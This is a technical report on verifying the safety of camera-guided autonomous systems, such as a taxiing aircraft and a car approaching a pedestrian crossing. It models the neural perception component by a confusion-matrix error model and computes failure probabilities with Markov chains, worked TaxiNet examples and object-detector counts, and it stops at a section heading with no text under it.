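# Replacing an image classifier with an error model built from its confusion matrix in system-level safety verification

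## The closed loop and the part that is replaced

System-level safety verification is the mathematical analysis of a whole machine to find out whether, or how often, it will reach a dangerous state. This is difficult for machines that steer by camera, because they rely on a neural network to interpret the images, and both the network and the range of images it may receive are too complicated to analyse exactly. Since about 2021, several research groups have replaced the camera and the network in the model with a small random component that gives wrong answers as often as the network did on a set of labelled test images. The rest of the machine is conventional engineering, so existing software can compute a probability of failure for the resulting model.

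### An aircraft on a taxiway

A recurring example in this work is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a cycle. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway. A perception network called TaxiNet turns the photograph into two numbers, the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the centre line in degrees). A controller uses these numbers to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft then moves to a new position according to its dynamics (the physics of its motion), and the camera takes the next photograph.

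This is a closed-loop system because its actions change what its sensors pick up next. The true state is the aircraft's actual position and heading, and the estimated state is TaxiNet's output. The controller acts on the estimated state, but the aircraft moves from its true state, so errors in the estimate can be dangerous.

The team's industrial partner supplied two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line so that it never leaves the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre beyond that angle. The analysis must calculate the probability that an aircraft starting on the centre line and pointing along it breaks either requirement within a given number of steps.

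### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a perception network by its accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly. Converting accuracy into a probability of leaving the taxiway requires knowing the rest of the loop.

Misclassifications that count equally in an accuracy score can have different effects on the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway and pointing further left. If TaxiNet outputs the correct heading but a position only slightly left of centre, the controller in the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues turns right, as it would have done with the correct position. If TaxiNet instead outputs a position on the centre line and a heading straight ahead, the controller goes straight, and the aircraft is off the taxiway one step later.

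Errors also compound over successive steps. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives the example of a car that must stop just before a stretch of pavement where a pedestrian stands. Its hypothetical classifier recognises the pedestrian in 10 images out of 15, mistakes the person for some other object in 2, and reports an empty pavement in 3. The car slows down by one unit when the classifier reports a pedestrian or an object, and speeds up when it reports an empty pavement. At a starting speed of ten cells per step, the car has only just enough road to stop, so it needs nine reports in a row of a pedestrian or an object, followed by a correct report of a pedestrian. The probability of this sequence is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09 (the published value, 0.895, has its decimal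 point in the wrong place). A classifier that recognises the pedestrian in two images out of three therefore gets this car to stop where it should only about one time in eleven. The car generally does better from lower starting speeds, because it has spare steps in which to recover from a mistake.

Errors on the taxiway also compound because TaxiNet is most accurate on images taken from the centre line. A mistake that moves the aircraft away from the centre line therefore makes the next mistake more likely.

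### Why direct verification is hard

The obvious alternative is to prove properties of the network itself. Existing tools can prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region. Combined with a model of the dynamics, such proofs can cover a whole closed loop, provided the network has few inputs.

An image gives a controller many inputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies the same kind of taxiing problem with greyscale images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. A controller that receives the aircraft's position and heading directly has two inputs, while one that receives such an image has 128. The closed-loop methods divide the input space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input range in half gives 4 cells in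 the first case and about 3 × 10³⁸ in the second. The TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and passes them through 24 layers. In general, network verification works only for networks of modest size, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025).

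Even with a much faster tool, an engineer would still have to specify which images to verify. An engineer can write down a range of values for position and heading, but for images would have to define, as Katz and colleagues put it, "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Specifying the aircraft's position is not enough, because the image also changes with light, weather, and fresh skid marks on the ground. In *NNLander-VeriF*, which concerns aircraft landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) regard the lack of a mathematical model connecting the system's state to the camera image as a central challenge.

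Researchers have worked around this in several ways, all with limitations. Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate plausible runway images from a state and two random numbers, and joined it to the front of the controller network. The combined network has only four inputs, and they proved that it keeps the aircraft on the runway. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and real images may fall outside that set. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) avoids specifying the perception component. Its users state a requirement for the whole vehicle and search for runs that break it, which can expose failures but cannot show that there are none. For some cameras, mainly on road-following vehicles, researchers have written exact geometric models. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, consider these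 difficult to extend to visually complex scenes.

### Four concepts and a toy aircraft

The method described in the rest of this report relies on four concepts, and a toy aircraft with very few states is enough to introduce them.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how often the network reported each class on labelled test data. Let the toy aircraft be either at the centre of the taxiway or at its edge, and let there be 100 test images of each:

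| True state | Network reports "centre" | Network reports "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 90 | 10 |
| Edge | 20 | 80 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. When the aircraft is at the edge, the network reports "centre" with probability 0.2. (Some authors, Badithela and colleagues among them, put the true classes in the columns, and then it is the columns that add up to one.)

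A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next move depends only on the present state. The toy example needs a third state, "off", for an aircraft that has left the taxiway. Suppose that an aircraft at the centre stays there if the network is right (probability 0.9) and steers to the edge if the network wrongly reports "edge" (0.1). An aircraft at the edge returns to the centre if the network is right (0.8) and rolls off if the network is wrong (0.2). An aircraft that has rolled off stays off.

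A temporal property is a statement about a whole run of the system rather than a single moment, such as "the aircraft never leaves the taxiway". The run centre, edge, centre, centre satisfies this property, and the run centre, edge, off violates it. Temporal logics provide operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" for writing such statements in a form that software can process. In the logic that Păsăreanu and colleagues use, the query P=? [F off] returns the probability that the system eventually reaches "off". The probability that the aircraft never leaves is one minus this value. The toy aircraft is certain to leave if it taxis for ever, so a useful query for a chain like this one limits the number of steps.

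A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes such probabilities directly from the chain, without simulation. PRISM and Storm appear most often in this literature. In the toy example, the first few values are easy to compute by hand. An aircraft that starts at the centre cannot be off after one step. The probability that it is off is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 after two steps, 0.038 after three, and about 0.16 after ten. A chain with millions of states needs the software, and Badithela and colleagues mention successful analyses of chains with billions.

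The toy example also supports the earlier point about accuracy. The network in the table is right on 170 of 200 images, or 85%. Another network that recognises all the edge images but only 70 of the centre images also scores 85%. With this second network, the toy aircraft moves to the edge more often but always comes back, so its probability of leaving the taxiway is zero.

### The substitution

In the real system the camera and the network stand between the true state and the estimated state. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera as a random process. Given a true state *s*, it yields an image drawn from some distribution *c*(*s*), and the randomness covers everything about the scene that the state leaves out, such as the light, the weather or a passing sensor fault. The network *p* then turns the image into an estimate. Nobody can write down *c*(*s*). But the controller never receives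 the image, only the estimate, so the rest of the loop needs nothing more than the probability of each estimate in each true state:

α(*s*, *s*_est) = the probability that *p*(image) = *s*_est, when the image comes from *c*(*s*).

The perception model is a map α that replaces both the camera and the network. Each of its values is the confusion matrix count for a pair of true and estimated states, divided by the total count for that true state. The controller and the dynamics are unchanged. With α, the closed loop is a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyze.

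The size of α depends on the number of different estimates, not the number of network parameters, so verification takes no more computation for a network a thousand times larger. An analyst needs only the network's answers on the test images, not access to the camera or knowledge of the network's inner workings. Developers already compute confusion matrices anyway.

For α, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs to the network stays fixed over time and that the test images are representative, which they define as independently drawn samples from that same distribution. They describe relaxing these assumptions as a challenging but important task for future research.

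The test images are assumed to be representative of service conditions and independent of each other, and either assumption can fail. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an outdoor vision system that is trained in summer and then has to work in snow. Its confusion matrix may be accurate for summer, but the failure probability computed from that matrix is a poor guide to winter performance. A hundred consecutive frames from a single taxi run are hardly a hundred independent samples of what the camera will meet in service. The chain also draws a new estimate at every step as if successive frames were unrelated, which is doubtful for real video.

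Even if both assumptions hold, α is estimated from a finite number of images, and it assigns the same error rate to every position in a discrete state. Cleaveland and colleagues criticise earlier confusion-matrix models, including the 2021 model of Badithela and colleagues, for not accounting for either source of error and assuming that the model covers the real system's behaviour. This seems a fair description of the 2021 work. Păsăreanu and colleagues do at least compute confidence intervals to account for the finite data.

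### Where the approach came from

Researchers analyzed the effects of sensor error before they used deep networks for perception. *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) starts with robot controllers that provably satisfy their specifications if the sensors are perfect, then computes the probability that the specifications still hold when the sensors make errors.

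Badithela and colleagues introduced the confusion matrix as the source of the error probabilities. For every vehicle state and every class the network might report, their algorithm finds where the controller would take the vehicle and adds the matching entry of the confusion matrix to the probability of that move. They proved that the resulting chain gives the same probability of meeting a specification as a direct calculation over the system's possible paths. The setting was restricted to runs in which the object by the road never changes, and each true class of object needs its own chain.

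Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, searched for good controllers rather than checking an existing one. Their model has separate variables for the true state of the environment and the network's estimate of it. The controller can use only the estimate and the results of any run-time checks on the image, while the model checker evaluates safety using the true state. Without that separation, the search could select a controller that relies on information no real controller would have. In the 2024 version, they present controller synthesis and their way of quantifying the network's uncertainty as new. They cite the other two papers as applying confusion matrices to systems whose controller already exists.

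Păsăreanu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the 2022 paper, applied its perception model to the simpler problem of a fixed controller. This let them analyse TaxiNet, using a network and 11,108 test images from an industrial project.

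## Choosing the states and counting the classifier's errors

An analyst can build the perception model α before modelling the rest of the system. The analyst first chooses a finite set of states and cuts continuous quantities into bins, then labels every test image with its true state, runs the network on the images, counts its answers in a confusion matrix, and divides each row by its total. Labelling, running and counting are routine for anyone who develops neural networks. Choosing the states and bins takes judgement, and the choice affects every probability that the model checker later computes.

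### States and bins

The states must include everything the safety requirements and the dynamics depend on. For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues use position and heading. They leave out speed to keep the model simple, although a real controller might receive speed as an input. They also assume the image contains enough information to recover the state. This is reasonable for position and heading, but no network could recover the aircraft's speed from a single photograph.

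TaxiNet outputs real numbers, but a confusion matrix needs classes, so the team divided both the true values and the network's outputs into bins. Watson and colleagues, who later analysed the same system, give the bin edges. The five position bins are each 3.2 metres wide. The centre bin covers 1.6 metres on either side of the line, the left and right bins cover 1.6 to 4.8 metres, and the far-left and far-right bins cover 4.8 to 8 metres. The three heading bins are each about 23 degrees wide. "Straight ahead" covers angles up to about 11.7 degrees either way, and "pointing left" and "pointing right" cover larger angles on each side, up to 35 degrees.

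Together these make 15 states. A sixteenth state, failure, means that the aircraft has broken either safety requirement. No test images are labeled as failure, and the model does not need any, because a run ends when the aircraft fails.

The bin edges determine what counts as an error. When an aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line, it belongs in the centre bin, so a TaxiNet estimate of 1.7 metres right is in the wrong bin despite being only 20 centimetres out, while an estimate of 1.5 metres left counts as correct despite being 3 metres out. Near misses that cross a bin edge are probably common, since TaxiNet's position estimates are wrong by 1.185 metres on average and its heading estimates by 7.86 degrees.

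Narrower bins would describe the aircraft's motion more exactly but leave fewer images for each state. The test set has 11,108 images, an average of about 740 per state. Halving the width of every bin would produce 60 states with an average of about 185 images each, and the states at the edge of the taxiway would have far fewer. With wide bins, the network's error rate may vary within a bin, and the model ignores that variation, so bin width affects whether the final result is sound.

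### From counts to probabilities

Let C[*s*, *ŝ*] be the number of test images with true state *s* for which the network reported state *ŝ*. The perception model is

α(*s*, *ŝ*) = C[*s*, *ŝ*] / Σ C[*s*, ·],

where the sum runs over everything the network reported for images with true state *s*. Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained these counts for TaxiNet's heading estimates, with the resulting probabilities here in brackets:

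| True heading | Reported straight (0) | Reported left (1) | Reported right (2) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (0) | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left (1) | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right (2) | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, for example, the model makes TaxiNet report "left" with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. Because of the zero in the second row, an aircraft pointing left can never be reported as pointing right in the model, but 2,101 images cannot show that this error is impossible.

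Because each row is divided by its own total, α does not depend on how often each state appears in the test set. This is useful because the test set contains more than three times as many straight-ahead images as images of either other heading, and an aircraft in service may divide its time quite differently. The images within a row still have to be typical of what the camera would see in that state.

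Anyone reusing a published confusion matrix should first check whether the true class is in the rows or the columns. Badithela and colleagues put it in the columns, and the entries in their 2021 paper are already divided by class size. The TaxiNet table has the true class in the rows. A reader who assumed it was in the columns would divide by the column totals and calculate the probability that an aircraft pointing right is reported as pointing straight ahead as 148/1,165, or 0.13, when the correct value is 0.38. The safest check is to compare the row and column totals with the number of labelled images in each class.

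Precision is the wrong measure here, although developers often quote it. It is the share of the network's reports of a class that are correct, which is the probability of the true state given the report. The Markov chain uses the probability of each report given the true state. The two can differ widely. TaxiNet recognises 96% of the images in which the aircraft points left, but only 2,010 of its 4,360 "left" reports are correct, a precision of 46%. Precision also depends on the mix of test images. With twice as many straight-ahead images and the same error rates, it would fall to 31%, although the network and its α would be unchanged. Definitions of precision also vary. Badithela and colleagues compute it from error rates instead of raw counts, and their 2021 formula gives 79% for the same table.

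Each diagonal entry of α is the recall for one class, the share of that true class that the network recognises. α also includes the other entries in each row because the controller's response depends on which wrong answer it receives.

### What the counts show a developer

The position counts, with the bins arranged from left to right, are as follows:

| True position | Rep. far left | Rep. left | Rep. centre | Rep. right | Rep. far right | Images |
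|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 101 | 145 | 152 | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| Left | 11 | 992 | 1,686 | 4 | 0 | 2,693 |
| Centre | 0 | 40 | 3,440 | 604 | 0 | 4,084 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1,119 | 2,173 | 8 | 3,304 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 151 | 254 | 224 | 629 |

TaxiNet puts 62% of the images in the correct position bin and 70% in the correct heading bin. It recognises the centre position 84% of the time, but far right only 36% and far left only 25%. Most of its errors place the aircraft closer to the centre line than it is. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good results at the centre to training data in which the aircraft mostly follows the line, and suggest training on more varied scenarios.

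They also observe that TaxiNet does better when the aircraft points left than when it points right, and suggest the camera's position as a possible reason. The counts also support another explanation, that TaxiNet is biased towards "left". It reports "left" about twice as often as it should and "right" only about 60% as often as it should. A network with this bias will recognise most left headings even if it isn't especially good at telling them apart from the others.

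Their claim that TaxiNet makes no blatant errors, such as confusing the left side of the taxiway with the right, is slightly too strong. Of the 7,024 images taken with the aircraft away from the centre, TaxiNet reported four from the left bin as right and four from the right bin as left. None of these eight came from the two outer bins, where such a mistake would be most dangerous. TaxiNet confused left and right more often for heading, reporting 211 images of an aircraft pointing right, or 11% of such images, as pointing left.

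### Separate matrices or a joint one

Păsăreanu and colleagues use one matrix for position and another for heading, and multiply the probabilities. This keeps the chain simple, but it assumes that the error rate for position is the same at every heading, that the error rate for heading is the same at every position, and that the two errors occur independently on any given image. A joint matrix, with a row for each pair of position and heading, needs none of these assumptions, and the team note that it would be more precise.

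The aircraft at the far left and pointing left leaves the taxiway at the next step if TaxiNet outputs both "centre" and "straight ahead". The separate matrices give this double error a probability of 0.382 × 0.043, or about 0.017. With the same two error rates, the actual probability could be as high as 0.043, if every image that causes the heading error also causes the position error, or as low as zero, if the two errors never coincide.

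Watson and colleagues built joint matrices from the same Boeing images, one for bright and one for dark conditions, and published the counts for four of the 15 states. These are enough for a partial test of the separate matrices. For an aircraft left of the line and pointing straight ahead, the bright and dark counts add up as follows:

| Report | Images | Share in the joint counts | Probability from the separate matrices |
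|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight ahead | 248 | 9–15% | 42% |
| Centre, pointing left | 804 | 30–49% | 19% |
| Centre, pointing right | 4 | 0.1–0.2% | 1.3% |
| Left, straight ahead (correct) | 600 | 22–36% | 25% |

The shares are given as ranges because the published excerpt omits the other eleven possible reports. The total for this state must be at least 1,656, the sum of the four counts, and at most 2,693, the number of images taken from the left bin.

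For this state, the separate matrices predict that TaxiNet will output "centre, straight ahead" 42% of the time, but the joint counts put the figure at 15% at most. The separate matrices also understate how often the most common output, "centre, pointing left", occurs. Both values in that output are wrong, but the error is harmless because the controller turns right, as it would with the correct estimate. When the controller receives "centre, straight ahead", it does not turn, and the aircraft stays left of the line. The separate matrices therefore make the system look worse than it is in this state, though the same simplification could hide a danger in another.

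A joint matrix is harder to estimate because it has 225 probabilities, compared with 34 in the two separate matrices combined, and the images are spread over 15 rows. The 398 far-left images are split among three headings, which leaves about 130 per row on average, and fewer if the analyst also separates bright images from dark ones. For TaxiNet, the joint matrix still seems the better choice, at least for states with many images, because the separate matrices fit the data so poorly.

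### When the network's output is not the state

The matrices so far are square, because the network estimates exactly the quantities that make up the state. Watson and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2025. Their model has a set of states *S* and a separate set *Y* of possible network outputs, and each row contains the probabilities of the outputs in *Y*. The counting and dividing are unchanged:

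α(*s*)(*y*) = C(*s*, *y*) / Σ C(*s*, ·).

The result is a confusion matrix only if *S* and *Y* are the same set. In general it is a rectangular table.

The state may need to include information that the sensor cannot provide. The second system that Watson and colleagues study is a simulated model race car with a laser scanner. Its state consists of the car's sideways position, forward position, heading, and the number of time steps it has spent on the current stretch of track. The model needs the step count because the car fails if it takes more than 30 steps to finish a stretch, but a laser scan cannot measure it. The simulator let the team generate as much data as they wanted. They trained the network on 1,000 simulated scans from each state in each type of track segment and tested it on a second set of the same size, so even the rarest state's row in the confusion matrix was based on as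 many scans as any other row.

The rectangular form also lets an analyst merge outputs that the controller treats alike. In the TaxiNet model, these are "left" and "far left", and "right" and "far right". Merging each pair would reduce the position reports from five to three without changing the controller's behaviour. The true positions would have to stay separate, because an aircraft at the far left, unlike one in the left bin, is one step from leaving the taxiway. Merging also gives a fairer picture of the network, which classifies only 25% of far-left images correctly but reports some position on the left for 62% of them.

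### Object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector has to find and classify every object in a scene, so the analyst must decide what a single count stands for. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, propose two changes to the confusion matrix to account for this. Their example is again a car that must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. They assume that only the car moves and that it locates objects perfectly.

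A conventional confusion matrix counts each object once. The classes are "pedestrian", "obstacle" (any other object) and "empty". If the detector misses an object, the matrix records its output as "empty". For a scene with several objects, the error model multiplies their probabilities, which assumes the detector finds or misses each one independently.

The first change makes the matrix depend on distance. The analyst divides the distance from the car into intervals, sorts the labelled objects into them, and builds a separate matrix for each interval. As the car approaches the crossing, the model switches to the matrix for the current interval.

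The second change replaces object classes with logical propositions. A planner stops for a group of pedestrians 20 metres ahead regardless of how many there are, so each new label is the set of propositions that are true, such as "there is a pedestrian" or "there is an obstacle". Two propositions give four labels: neither, pedestrian only, obstacle only, and both. Each image now counts once per distance interval, however many objects it contains. A detector that finds two of five pedestrians is then correct, and the matrix records how often the label is correct without assuming independence between objects.

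The propositions should match the distinctions the planner makes. If the planner responds differently to cars, bicycles and traffic cones, each needs its own proposition. But each additional proposition doubles the number of labels, so ten propositions would need a matrix with 1,024 rows.

### Results for two detectors

The team tested both changes on YOLOv3, a widely used camera-based detector, using images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022), the first version of the work, gives counts for the first 85 scenes. Within 10 metres of the car, YOLOv3 found 31 of 158 pedestrians (20%) and 191 of 925 obstacles (21%). With proposition labels, it correctly reported "pedestrian only" in 22 of 85 cases (26%) and "obstacle only" in 184 of 538 (34%).

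The computed probability that the car meets its safety requirements was also low, at around 20%. At low speeds, it roughly doubled when the team replaced the single matrix with distance-dependent ones, presumably because the single matrix applies the error rates for distant objects to near ones. Proposition labels also raised the probability. Higher speeds lowered it under every matrix, as in the team's 2021 example.

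These figures are not estimates for a real car. The detector was trained on a different collection of images and used only a camera, and the model has no tracking, so detections in one frame do not carry over to the next. The experiment does show that the same detector on the same images can produce quite different system-level probabilities, depending on how the analyst counts its errors.

A later thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeats the exercise with PointPillars, a stronger detector that uses laser scans, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes. Its counts for 10-metre intervals make it possible to see how much distance matters:

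| Distance | Pedestrians correctly detected | Obstacles correctly detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% of 2,907 | 90% of 6,329 |
| 11–20 m | 66% of 8,222 | 86% of 14,442 |
| 21–30 m | 62% of 6,887 | 77% of 16,857 |
| 31–40 m | 60% of 5,484 | 69% of 15,410 |
| 41–50 m | no pedestrians | 62% of 11,327 |

The separate matrices are clearly worthwhile for obstacles, because a single matrix would use a rate of 76% everywhere, which is too low for near obstacles and too high for distant ones. For pedestrians the rate hardly changes up to 40 metres, so a single matrix would be nearly as accurate. Beyond 40 metres there are no labelled pedestrians, so the formula for α divides zero by zero, and the analyst has to start the car closer to the crossing or assume a value for α.

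The chapter also describes a fault in the proposition labels. A laser scanner covers all directions, so "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" can be true because of someone standing behind the car. If the detector finds that person and misses another on the crossing, the matrix records a correct answer. The remedy is to divide each distance interval into patches about as wide as a car (2.5 metres) and evaluate the propositions separately in each patch. Between 1 and 10 metres, this lowers the success rate for "pedestrian only" from 72% to 65%. The computed safety probabilities are highest with proposition labels for the whole interval, lower with patches, and lowest with conventional object labels.

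The patches seem the most defensible of the three, because they correspond to the grid on which the planner makes its decisions. Without that constraint, an analyst might choose the labels that produce the best result. Even the highest computed probabilities are far below the safety levels of 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the chapter says are usually expected for such systems. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 only when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

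The "empty" class is a problem in both sets of results. The 2022 counts leave out detections that match no labelled object because such objects are considered irrelevant to the evaluation. The matrix therefore shows 3,227 empty cases, all correctly reported, and a car modelled with it will never brake for something that is not there. The proposition counts in the later chapter include false detections but no cases in which the detector correctly reported nothing. Dividing these counts by the class total would give a detector that never recognises an empty road. The chapter's results are unaffected because it computes probabilities only for a pedestrian or an obstacle at the crossing, but nobody could use the counts for "empty" to model an empty crossing.

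### Newer detectors and vision-language models

Recent work with other aims also uses labels tied to the driving task. *TRIM* (2026) describes a run-time monitor that tries to recognise when a 3D object detector has missed something. It labels a frame as an error only if the detector misses a road user in the corridor ahead of the car, up to 50 metres away and 5.5 metres to either side. This is similar to the patches, but the label has only two values. It does not record what the detector missed or where, and a box more than 3 metres out of place counts the same as no box. A controller that treats pedestrians differently from lorries would need more detail.

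The errors of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can be counted in the same way. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a 2025 paper, gives a confusion matrix for a model that detects hazards around a mobile robot. The model missed the hazard in 15 of the 97 images that had one and raised a false alarm on 20 of the 99 that did not. Dividing by the row totals gives error probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, the only two that a two-state perception model needs. The true labels are people's judgements of what looks hazardous, so the true state is less certain than an aircraft's position in metres.

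In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA on 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the procedure would work for newer ones. The team relabelled the images by hand because earlier studies had found mistakes in the original labels. They then asked each model for a plain list of the relevant objects in view and compared the lists automatically. They aimed to help engineers choose between models before deployment. No published work yet seems to feed such counts into a Markov chain.

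Several details would need to change first. The models were instructed to ignore pedestrians on pavements, so the counts would be useless for a car that has to stop for someone waiting at the kerb. A list of objects contains no distances, so the analyst would have to take these from the dataset's measurements. Vision-language models also sometimes decline to process an image, a failure that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues list alongside invented and overlooked objects. The rectangular matrix of Watson and colleagues can record this in an extra column for "no answer", provided the analyst also specifies what the controller does when it receives no answer.

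## Building the Markov chain and computing the failure probability

Once an analyst has α, the controller and the dynamics determine the rest of the chain. In a true state *s*, the perception model draws an estimate *ŝ*, the controller *g* responds with the action *g*(*ŝ*), and the dynamics *f* take the system to its next state, *f*(*s*, *g*(*ŝ*)). Only the draw is random. The probability of moving from *s* to *s′* is therefore the total probability of all the estimates that lead there:

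P(*s*, *s′*) = Σ α(*s*, *ŝ*), summed over every *ŝ* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*ŝ*)) = *s′*.

Watson and colleagues write this composition rule as a single formula, but their printed version omits *s* from the arguments of *f*. Taken literally, it would mean that the aircraft's next position does not depend on its present one.

The analyst does not have to identify harmless errors, because this sum counts a wrong estimate that triggers the right action towards the same move as the correct estimate.

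### The 2021 algorithm

The algorithm of Badithela and colleagues applies this rule to a vehicle that passes an object by the road. It takes the vehicle's states, the controller, the possible reports, the confusion matrix and the true class of the object, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set the probability of every move to zero.
2. Take the vehicle states one at a time, and mark each as a possible starting state.
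3. For each state, go through the classes that the network might report.
4. Find the state to which the controller would take the vehicle after that report.
5. Look up the probability of the report in the confusion matrix, in the column for the true class.
6. Add it to the probability of the move from the old state to the new one.
7. After the last state, return the completed table of moves.

Step 6 has to add the probability to any value already stored for the same move, because several reports can lead to that move. In the team's pedestrian example, the car slows down by one unit whether the network reports a pedestrian (10/15) or some other object (2/15), so the probability of slowing down is 12/15. A program that overwrote the first value with the second would incorrectly give 2/15.

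As published, step 2 gives every state an initial probability of 1, but a Markov chain's initial probabilities must add up to 1 across all states. This error is harmless because the analyst chooses one starting state before running the model checker.

This takes little computation. The example has a road of 65 cells and speeds from 0 to 10, which gives 715 vehicle states. With three possible reports for each state, the program runs steps 4 to 6 only 2,145 times. The team then used Storm to compute the probabilities. They note that handling a controller that sometimes chooses at random requires only a small change, splitting each report's probability among the moves that might follow it.

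In step 5, the car's chain uses the same column of the confusion matrix throughout because the pedestrian's true class doesn't change. The taxiing aircraft's true state is its position and heading, which change as it moves, so its chain uses a different row of α after each move.

### What the consistency proof establishes

Badithela and colleagues first define the probability of meeting a specification without using a Markov chain. For every path the vehicle could take from its starting state, they multiply the probabilities of the moves, then add up the products for the paths that meet the specification. Calculating the probability this way is inefficient because three possible reports at each step give 59,049 sequences of reports over ten steps.

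The proof shows that the chain gives the same probability as the definition. Misclassification is the only source of randomness in the system, so each move has the same probability in both. The chain and the definition also have the same paths from that starting state, so the two sums have the same terms. An analyst can therefore compute the probability with a standard model checker.

Both sides of the equation take their probabilities from the confusion matrix, so the proof does not show that the answer is right for a real vehicle. If the matrix is wrong for the conditions on the road, the definition and the chain will give the same wrong number. The definition also assumes that successive errors are independent, so the proof does not test that assumption.

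### Two moves of the aircraft by hand

The TaxiNet model of Păsăreanu and colleagues is small enough to work through with a calculator. Its controller treats "left" and "far left" alike, and "right" and "far right" alike, which leaves nine cases:

| Reported position | Reported heading: left | Reported heading: straight | Reported heading: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
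| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

If the aircraft points straight ahead and goes straight, its state does not change. If it turns right, it moves one position bin to the right and points right. From there, a left turn straightens it within the same bin, going straight moves it another bin to the right, and a second right turn exceeds the heading limit. Left turns work the same way in the opposite direction.

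Suppose the aircraft starts at the centre, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet's counts for the centre position give probabilities of 0.0098 for "left", 0.8423 for "centre" and 0.1479 for "right". For a straight heading, they give 0.304 for "left", 0.675 for "straight" and 0.021 for "right". The model draws the two estimates independently, so the probability of each combined report is a product. (The results below come from the unrounded counts.)

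| Reported position and heading | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 0.8423 × 0.675 = 0.5685 | Go straight |
| Right, left | 0.1479 × 0.304 = 0.0450 | Go straight |
| Left, right | 0.0098 × 0.021 = 0.0002 | Go straight |
| Right, straight | 0.1479 × 0.675 = 0.0998 | Turn left |
| Centre, right | 0.8423 × 0.021 = 0.0177 | Turn left |
| Right, right | 0.1479 × 0.021 = 0.0031 | Turn left |
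| Centre, left | 0.8423 × 0.304 = 0.2561 | Turn right |
| Left, straight | 0.0098 × 0.675 = 0.0066 | Turn right |
| Left, left | 0.0098 × 0.304 = 0.0030 | Turn right |

Adding up the products for each action, as the composition rule requires, gives probabilities of 0.614 for going straight, 0.121 for turning left and 0.266 for turning right. Going straight is correct here, so the controller takes the wrong action almost 39% of the time. Most of the right turns come from a single report, "centre, pointing left", because TaxiNet reports "left" too often.

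No single move from this starting state can break a safety requirement. A second wrong turn in the same direction can. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is in the right bin and points right. It turns right again only in these cases:

- TaxiNet reports "centre" and "left": 0.3387 × 0.1070 = 0.0362
- TaxiNet reports "left" and "straight": 0.0012 × 0.3773 = 0.0005
- TaxiNet reports "left" and "left": 0.0012 × 0.1070 = 0.0001

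The total is about 0.037. After a wrong left turn, the aircraft is in the left bin and points left, a heading that TaxiNet recognises 96% of the time. It turns left again only if TaxiNet reports its position as "right" and its heading as "straight", which has a probability of 0.0015 × 0.0433, or about 0.00006.

The probability of exceeding the heading limit within two moves is then

0.2657 × 0.0368 + 0.1206 × 0.00006 = 0.00978 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0098.

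Nearly all of this risk lies on the right-hand side. TaxiNet's bias towards "left" causes the first wrong turn, and its poor recognition of right headings allows the second. To lower this risk, a developer would collect more images of aircraft pointing right. Further improving recognition of left headings would barely reduce it.

### The same model in PRISM

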